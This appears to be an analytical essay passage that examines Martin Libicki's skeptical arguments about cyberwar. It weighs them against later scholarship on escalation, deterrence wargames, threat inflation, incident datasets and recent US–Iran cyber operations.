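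Libicki argues that cyber conflict limits itself. In the short run, a country under heavy attack can back up its data and disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online. Power grids, he points out, ran well enough before the Internet. In the long run, it can build computers with their basic instructions fixed in the hardware, so that malicious code cannot change them. Countries put up with weaknesses because open, flexible systems are convenient, and they could give up some of that convenience if attacks became bad enough. Two countries could therefore retaliate against each other up to a very high level "without creating unlimited damage."

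A war fought with physical force can escalate further than one fought only with cyberattacks. Millions can die even if nobody uses nuclear weapons, and Libicki saw no obvious point between a border raid and the destruction of cities where both sides would stop. Answering a cyberattack with bombs would also bring the two countries a step closer to nuclear war.

The comparison is persuasive about the worst case on each side but less reassuring about anything milder. Libicki expected disconnection to preserve most of a country's functions "at the cost of annoyance", but ransomware has since contributed to deaths in hospitals that lost their computers for weeks. Libicki also acknowledges that retaliation limited to cyberspace could set off escalating attacks, in which the United States would have more to lose than Iran because it depends more on its networks.

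### The price of September 12

Libicki gives two sets of figures comparing the damage from the September 11 attacks with the cost of the American response. The Cato Institute chapter puts the damage at roughly $100 billion and the cost of the two wars that followed at no less than $1.5 trillion, or 15 times as much. The testimony puts the damage at more than $200 billion and the additional spending at over $1 trillion, or about 5 times as much. Both texts give 3,000 deaths in the attacks and about 6,000 American deaths in the wars, but leave out the Iraqis and Afghans who died.

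The threefold difference between the ratios matters little for Libicki's point, since the response cost far more than the attack on either set of figures. But the ratio can't be applied to a cyberattack, because the cost of a war depends on the enemy and the aims, and hardly at all on the cost of whatever started it. Libicki thought the attack in his scenario would do less than $1 billion in damage. Fifteen times that is less than $15 billion, a small fraction of what the wars after September 11 cost.

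The United States went to war in 2001 after watching 3,000 people die. Libicki expected a cyberattack to kill few people and produce few dramatic videos, and he writes in the chapter that the public cry for vengeance would probably be muted. If he was right about the damage, an overreaction on the scale of 2001 is less likely, which weakens the analogy. Iraq is probably the better parallel, because it had not carried out the September 11 attacks. An angry country with incomplete intelligence can go to war with the wrong enemy, and the intelligence could be worse after a cyberattack.

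The figures also leave out whatever the response achieved. Libicki told Congress that he was not criticizing the policies that followed September 11, but in the chapter he calls the response disproportionate. He doubts that two wars were the most cost-effective way to prevent another attack, particularly once airlines had fitted stronger cockpit doors.

### Does restraint invite more attacks?

Others at the two hearings thought Washington was too passive. Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee session, said Iran's attacks on the banks should provoke "a much more aggressive and powerful response", perhaps including counterattack. Michael Mazza of the American Enterprise Institute, speaking mainly about China, warned that a country that only played defense in cyberspace would probably lose. He wanted the United States to say clearly how it would respond to an attack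 on its infrastructure, and to consider holding exercises to demonstrate its abilities.

Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict who helped set up the first US military cyber command in 1998, and the political scientist Robert Jervis later developed this worry more carefully in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They discuss surveys in which Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were much less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. Libicki could take this as good news, because a calmer public gives a president more freedom in choosing a response. Healey and Jervis drew the opposite lesson, that if the United States won't take a cyberattack too seriously even when it kills people, an enemy may decide that a "potshot" is worth the risk.

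Libicki did not rule out retaliation. He accepted in the chapter that it could discourage further attacks if other countries agreed that it was proportionate and had hit the right target. Questioned at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, he answered the charge of weakness by arguing that a country makes cyberattacks more attractive when it keeps saying how much it fears them. Showing less fear would discourage an attacker who wants to cause alarm, but not one who wants to disable a port before a war.

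*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) offers some evidence on whether threats help, using a war game called Tantalus. Each player chooses a move, such as an attack, before seeing any threats from the other players. If a threat bears on the planned move, the player may change it, so the researchers can see which attacks were prevented by threats. In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped cyberattacks about as often as they stopped conventional attacks. Threats to retaliate by cyberattack worked less well than nuclear threats. Players facing a possible cyberattack made threats much less often than players facing a possible physical attack, as though they thought hacking was inevitable.

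This counts against Libicki's advice not to announce a deterrence policy, but it isn't decisive, partly because players in a game don't have to live with the consequences. The games are also older than Booth and Reddie's article, since Sandia National Laboratories' *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* dates the preliminary findings to September 2022. More importantly, Booth and Reddie describe how often a threat works, while Libicki worried about what happens when a threat fails and the government has to carry it out.

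In another set of games, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put US policymakers in the middle of a deadly cyberattack, after deterrence had failed. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri write in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that the policymakers had "no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict". Libicki had asked Congress to plan for the day after an attack, but the people who would have to manage that day still seemed to lack a plan.

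### When cyberattacks calm a crisis and when they inflame it

Actual events fit Libicki's argument better. When Healey and Jervis wrote in 2020, no state had answered another state's cyberattack with physical force. Israel had bombed a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. Healey and Jervis think that in fairly peaceful times, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal way to act.

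Their clearest example involves Iran. In June 2019, after attacks on oil tankers that the United States blamed on Iran, Iranian forces shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, but he let a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems go ahead. Iran did not respond with violence. The case supports Libicki's belief that a conflict in cyberspace can stay there, but it shows only how Iran reacted to an American cyberattack, while his scenario is about how Americans would react to an Iranian one.

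Healey and Jervis also warn that the calming effect may disappear when it matters most. They describe three ways for this to happen:

- **Spark:** cyberattacks grow more serious until one of them causes a crisis.
- **Pull Out the Big Guns:** a crisis that began over something else tempts governments into more aggressive hacking than they would risk in quiet times.
- **Escalation Inversion:** when war already looks likely, each side wants to use its cyber weapons early, before the other side strikes or repairs the flaws they depend on.

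The last of these contradicts Libicki's claim that nobody needs to shoot first. A cyberweapon can become useless overnight if the enemy fixes the flaw it exploits, so its owner has a reason to hurry, even though Libicki was right that a first strike cannot destroy the other side's hackers. Healey and Jervis add that it hardly matters whether striking first helps, as long as leaders believe it does. Libicki set his scenario in the kind of crisis where they expected the pressure release to fail.

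American policy has moved away from Libicki's advice. Since 2018 Cyber Command has followed a strategy called persistent engagement, continually disrupting foreign hackers' operations instead of waiting for an attack that demands a response. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed the theory behind it, argue that rivals in constant contact learn where the limits are and tacitly agree on them. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, reply that eight years of the strategy have brought no obvious reduction in hostile activity. They doubt that rivals can learn common limits when each side regards its own moves as acceptable and the other's as treachery. Libicki made a similar point to Congress in 2013, when he said an exchange of cyberattacks is "akin to playing tennis on a rock-strewn court" because what an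 attacker does, what he thinks he did and what the victim thinks he did may all differ.

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett replied in October. *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026) points out that many countries' national cyber strategies now draw on their theory. That shows the theory is influential, but not that it makes cyberspace more stable. Healey and Snyder's evidence is also limited, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the American operations. Healey and Snyder do offer a counterexample in which talking worked. The Obama administration made commercial hacking a central issue in its relations with China in 2013, and Chinese theft of business secrets later fell sharply.

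A confrontation over Iran's nuclear program eventually led to war, but in a different order from Libicki's scenario. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. During the fighting, Predatory Sparrow, a group many researchers connect to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It also took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and made the money unrecoverable. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that cyber and space operations had come first, to disrupt Iran's communications. In March a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, whose ordering and shipping were badly disrupted. This was close to what Libicki had imagined Iran doing, but the United States was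 already bombing Iran, so no one can tell from this attack whether Washington would have gone to war over it.

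## The essay's reception and the dispute over threat inflation

"Don't Buy the Cyberhype" seems to have drawn little published response. Direct replies are hard to find, though some may exist. RAND reposted half of the essay, and the Cato Institute included it in a list of writings by "cyberskeptics". Cato says these writers generally support sensible security measures but think people have greatly exaggerated the threat from cyberattacks.

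Other writers mostly discussed Libicki's longer works. Aitel (2011), a computer security researcher, criticized an earlier article in which Libicki suggested that American hacking skill could make rivals afraid to rely on computers in their own militaries. Aitel saw no evidence that militaries let such fears affect what they deployed, and objected that Libicki treated Stuxnet as an aberration. Libicki took much the same view of Stuxnet in the Cato Institute chapter, so that objection still applied in 2013.

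In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange with Lucas Kello of Oxford University, the political scientist Jon Lindsay praised Libicki's books and complained that Kello had never engaged with Libicki's arguments. Lindsay did not mention the essay, though he cited another skeptical article from *Foreign Affairs*.

### Who gains from alarm

Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had already tried to explain why Americans might be hearing too much about cyberwar. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011) uses the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall's definition of threat inflation, which is an attempt by elites to create concern that goes "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The word "attempt" suggests intent, but the definition does not make clear whether an official who sincerely overestimates a danger is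 inflating it.

Their explanation starts with secrecy. Officials say their evidence is classified, reporters repeat the claims without naming the officials, and politicians then cite the news reports as if they were independent confirmation. In September 2002, *The New York Times* reported, on the word of anonymous officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day. Department of Energy experts thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

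Brito and Watkins pointed to a similar case from April 2009, when *The Wall Street Journal* relied on unnamed intelligence officials to report that Chinese and Russian spies had penetrated the American power grid. Three months later the chair of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity quoted the article at a hearing.

Many people also stood to gain from more spending on cybersecurity. Defense contractors that expected cuts in ordinary military spending opened cybersecurity divisions. Communities in 18 states competed for a planned military cyber headquarters, and Bossier City, Louisiana, began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, was a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, when he warned in *The Washington Post* that the power grid was in jeopardy. Taxpayers pay for any unnecessary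 spending, but each pays too little to have much reason to object.

Brito and Watkins compare this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Air Force, which wanted money for missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviets still had fewer than 100. The missile gap is a much clearer case than cyberwar, because missiles can be counted in a way that a foreign government's ability to cause blackouts cannot.

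The argument's weakness is that companies also make money from real dangers, so the contractors' profits are a reason to check their claims but don't show that the claims are false. Brito and Watkins recognize this, and they accept Stuxnet as good evidence of a threat because outsiders could examine its code. They also had a policy to defend, since they opposed new regulation of the Internet, but they were right to demand evidence that the public could check. They had rejected the story about hackers and the Brazilian blackout two years before Libicki repeated it.

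### Mistaken or self-interested

In the free half of the essay, Libicki says that people perceive the risk as far greater than it is, which could be an honest mistake. He does not accuse anyone there of profiting from alarm. He came closest to an accusation the next year. In *Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist*, Libicki (2014) mentions the Defense Science Board's talk of a nuclear response and remarks that there is "nothing quite like a good nuclear analogy" for rallying people who want an independent cyber force. The joke is about how such people use the comparison, and he does not say that the board's members wanted bigger budgets.

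He also offers more innocent explanations. Secrecy makes public debate difficult, but he thinks some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learns that you know about a flaw will fix it. Many people also find the subject hard to understand.

Like Libicki, Benjamin Friedman and Christopher Preble of the Cato Institute opposed a military response to cyberattacks, but they made a stronger accusation. In *A military response to cyberattacks is preposterous* (2011), they called cyberattacks "the latest bogeyman to justify our bloated national security state". The Cato Institute republished Libicki's chapter in 2020 as part of its Project on Threat Inflation, so the label "threat inflation" comes more from his publisher than from him.

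Libicki thought that events could correct leaders who overestimated cyberwar. If Friedman and Preble were right, more evidence would not be enough to end the alarm, because the people raising it would still have a reason to continue.

### What the other skeptics claim

Libicki's fellow skeptics were often answering different questions. In the article and later book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Thomas Rid asked whether a cyberattack can be an act of war at all. He said that an act of war must be violent, a means to an end, and political in its purpose, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. A reviewer for War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, imagined code that disables the catapults on a $15 billion aircraft carrier. The attack would make the carrier useless without hurting anyone, and the reviewer thought it would be part of warfare.

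The example shows that hacking can matter in a war, which is compatible with Rid's view that hacking alone is not war. But Rid's definition is little help in judging how much to worry about an attack, because one that cost tens of billions of dollars could still fall outside it.

Erik Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), asked what a country could achieve by hacking and argued that the Internet is generally a poor substitute for physical force for conquering or coercing another country. Byman (2013), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, summarizes a further conclusion, that cyber technology favors countries that are already strong.

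Lindsay, who was working with Gartzke on a related project, explains in his exchange with Kello why hacking is a poor tool for coercion. A threat works only if the other side believes it, but a hacker who describes a planned attack convincingly enough also reveals which flaw to fix. A surprise attack avoids this problem, but its effects are temporary. Unless the attacker follows up with physical force, the victim recovers and may retaliate. This is a good argument against hacking as a way to win concessions, but it does not apply to an attacker who wants revenge or only needs to cut the power for a few hours before an invasion.

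### Counting cyberattacks

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness tried to settle the dispute with data in "The Fog of Cyberwar", which *Foreign Affairs* published nine months before Libicki's essay. They counted 95 cyberattacks between 2001 and 2011 among 124 pairs of rival states, only 20 of which had engaged in cyberconflict. They scored each attack from five, for minimal damage, to one, for an attack that directly killed someone. Hopkins reports in *Cyberwar* that the most severe attacks, Stuxnet and the spying program Flame, reached only three.

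In *The Fog of Reporting on Cyberwar*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security engineer Adam Shostack asked whether the count of incidents included the theft of military secrets from Lockheed Martin, which many people blamed on China, and the earlier break-in at the security company RSA that had prepared the way for it. He also pointed out that organizations keep many incidents quiet, and he could not find the underlying data.

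Valeriano and Maness later published both the data and their rules. A government must have carried out or approved an incident for it to count, and at least two sources must support the attribution. The target can be a private company if it matters to national security. By the time of their book, *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities*, they had 111 incidents for the same years, which they grouped into 45 disputes. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, extend the count to 192 incidents from 2000 to 2014:

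| Purpose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 97 | 51% |
| Disruption, such as taking down a website | 70 | 36% |
| Degradation, meaning an attempt to damage the target's capabilities | 25 | 13% |

Only about 5 percent of the incidents changed the target's behavior, and the data show no clear pattern of escalation. Valeriano and Maness conclude that states restrain themselves, partly because a victim can copy a cyberweapon and use it against the country that launched it.

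The published rules answer Shostack's question about what counted, but incidents that nobody reported are still missing. In a 2016 roundtable on the book (Choucri, Burton and colleagues), the political scientist Paul Diehl doubted that rival states had produced only 111 incidents in about a decade. He suspected that failed attacks and attacks on countries outside the West were especially likely to be missing. Valeriano and Maness replied that they knew of no significant incident they had missed, and that an attack nobody notices cannot influence its target. Leaving out unnoticed attacks is reasonable in a study of coercion, but undetected intruders may be the most important ones when judging the danger to a power grid.

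Lindsay, also writing in the roundtable, argued that if states hold back because they fear retaliation, then deterrence is working, and the scarcity of serious attacks shows little about how much damage one could do. He added that a study of air power before the Second World War would have found no evidence that bombers could wreck an industrial economy.

### Why Libicki wanted no grand strategist

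In his 2014 article, Libicki answers the comparison with air power, arguing against people who wanted a cyberwar version of Giulio Douhet or Billy Mitchell, its early champions. He writes that aircraft engineers were working against the unchanging laws of physics, while hackers work against defenders, who can change. A cyberattack also depends on a mistake in the target's software or in how people use it, and the target can correct mistakes. He allows, however, that security might get worse before it gets better.

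The article separates two kinds of attack that people often call cyberwar. Operational attacks support fighting by, for example, disabling an enemy's air defenses. Libicki thought these could be useful, though probably only modestly. Strategic attacks are meant to break an enemy's will directly, as Douhet thought bombing cities would. Libicki was much more doubtful about these.

He also argued that the damage from a cyberattack had a limit. Armed forces had no digital networks before the 1960s, so a cyberattack could at worst return them to that condition, provided they still had older methods to fall back on. If hackers could always take over any system they attacked, people would eventually give up networking, and the economy would return to about where it was in 1995. Advanced countries were not much poorer then, and bombing on the scale of the Second World War would do far more harm.

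This limit is weaker than it looks. Libicki concedes that societies may have changed in ways that are hard to reverse, in which case an attack could leave them worse off than if they had never built the networks. He replies that this could happen only once, and only to leaders who had badly underestimated the danger, but a single attack could still do serious harm.

The last part of the article most directly addresses Libicki's worry about how Washington would respond. He feared that an influential theory of cyberwar might encourage leaders to strike first at an enemy who seemed to be preparing an attack. It is hard to tell who is doing what in cyberspace, and harder to tell who is about to do it. Libicki saw a risk of "grave mistakes", especially if the president delegated the decision. A president could still make that mistake even if Rid's definition and Gartzke's doubts about coercion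 were both correct.

### The case for taking the danger seriously

Kello thought the skeptics were looking for the wrong kind of harm. In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013), he argued that cyberweapons were "expanding the range of possible harms between the concepts of war and peace". His examples become more destructive over time, from the flood of traffic that hit Estonia in 2007 to Stuxnet and the wiped computers at Aramco. He stressed that private hackers could start a crisis that governments would struggle to control. In 2007, Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's promise of collective defense.

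Lindsay replied that blockades, sanctions, piracy and espionage had existed between war and peace for centuries. He argued that hacking falls into the same category because it is not much use for conquest or coercion. He also criticized Kello for quoting officials' warnings without considering that the officials might be exaggerating, and cited research on the incentives that government agencies and security companies have to exaggerate.

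Kello answered the question of where all the catastrophic cyberattacks were by asking where all the nuclear attacks were. Fear of retaliation might explain why both are absent. Lindsay later found the same difficulty in the data on restraint. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is poor, because everyone knows what they can do since the United States destroyed two cities with them, and no cyberattack has done anything similar.

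Kello's argument does not depend on a catastrophe, however. He calls physical catastrophe perhaps "the least probable danger", and he also fears that a government will mistake espionage for preparations to attack. He and Libicki are close on this point, despite Kello's claim of a revolution and Libicki's warning against hype.

Others defend the Pearl Harbor comparison. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) includes a chapter titled "Why a Digital Pearl Harbor Makes Sense . . . and Is Possible". In their introduction, Perkovich and Levite write that cyber operations could cause massive disruption and, indirectly, many casualties. The history offers the comparison some support, since Japan attacked in 1941 to cripple the American fleet while it seized territory in Southeast Asia, and did not need the damage to be permanent. A country planning a quick war today might hope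 to gain time in the same way with a cyberattack on ports and communications. Lindsay accepts that surprise can help an attacker who follows up with force, but he advises anyone worried about a digital Pearl Harbor to remember what happened to Japan afterward.

The political scientist John Mueller, whose work also appears on the Cato Institute's list, has argued that the real Pearl Harbor was militarily closer to an inconvenience than a catastrophe. "Inconvenience" is a harsh word for an attack that killed more than 2,400 Americans, but the United States did rebuild its fleet quickly.

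Exaggeration also has a practical defense. In a news report excerpted by the political website Hot Air, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recalled challenging "one of the leading hypers" of the cyberthreat. The man agreed that there would be no Pearl Harbor but said he wanted people to pay attention because nobody was doing anything. Lewis said some people believed democracies act only after a disaster. He thought the man was probably right about this, but that the threat had been overhyped.

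This account is secondhand and the man is anonymous, but it is the clearest admission of deliberate threat inflation in the debate. His stated motive was public safety rather than money, and his concern was reasonable because many companies had neglected basic security. But the public cannot tell which warnings are meant literally. Exaggerated warnings also make it harder for a government to do very little after an attack, as Libicki had warned Congress.

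### Libicki's verdict in 2020

When the Cato Institute republished his chapter, Libicki wrote that most of what had happened since it first appeared had reinforced its lessons. He held that cyberspace was "unlikely to be a national security problem" and that an acute problem, "rare but intolerable", was becoming a chronic one, "common but tolerable". He observed that private security companies now quickly named the country behind most newsworthy attacks, and that conflicts that began in cyberspace had so far stayed there. He added that all this might change tomorrow. His comments were about the chapter rather than the essay.

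Critics could answer Libicki with one of his own examples, Russia's operations against the 2016 American election, which he describes as politically sophisticated. Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, which then appeared on WikiLeaks. Valeriano and Maness, who are hardly alarmists, thought the theft and release of the emails might have decided the election. The operation was a national security problem even though it caused no blackouts or deaths and the theft was espionage under the US government's definitions. It fits Kello's idea of harm between war and peace much better than it fits Libicki's forecast.

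They could also say that after seven years without a war between the United States and another major cyber power, no one had yet seen what such a country would do in one. The pandemic had also undermined his idea that a cyberattack could at worst send an economy back to 1995. Libicki himself observed that a large share of the workforce could work from home during lockdowns, which showed how essential the Internet had become. In 1995, most of those people would have had to go to the office or stop working.
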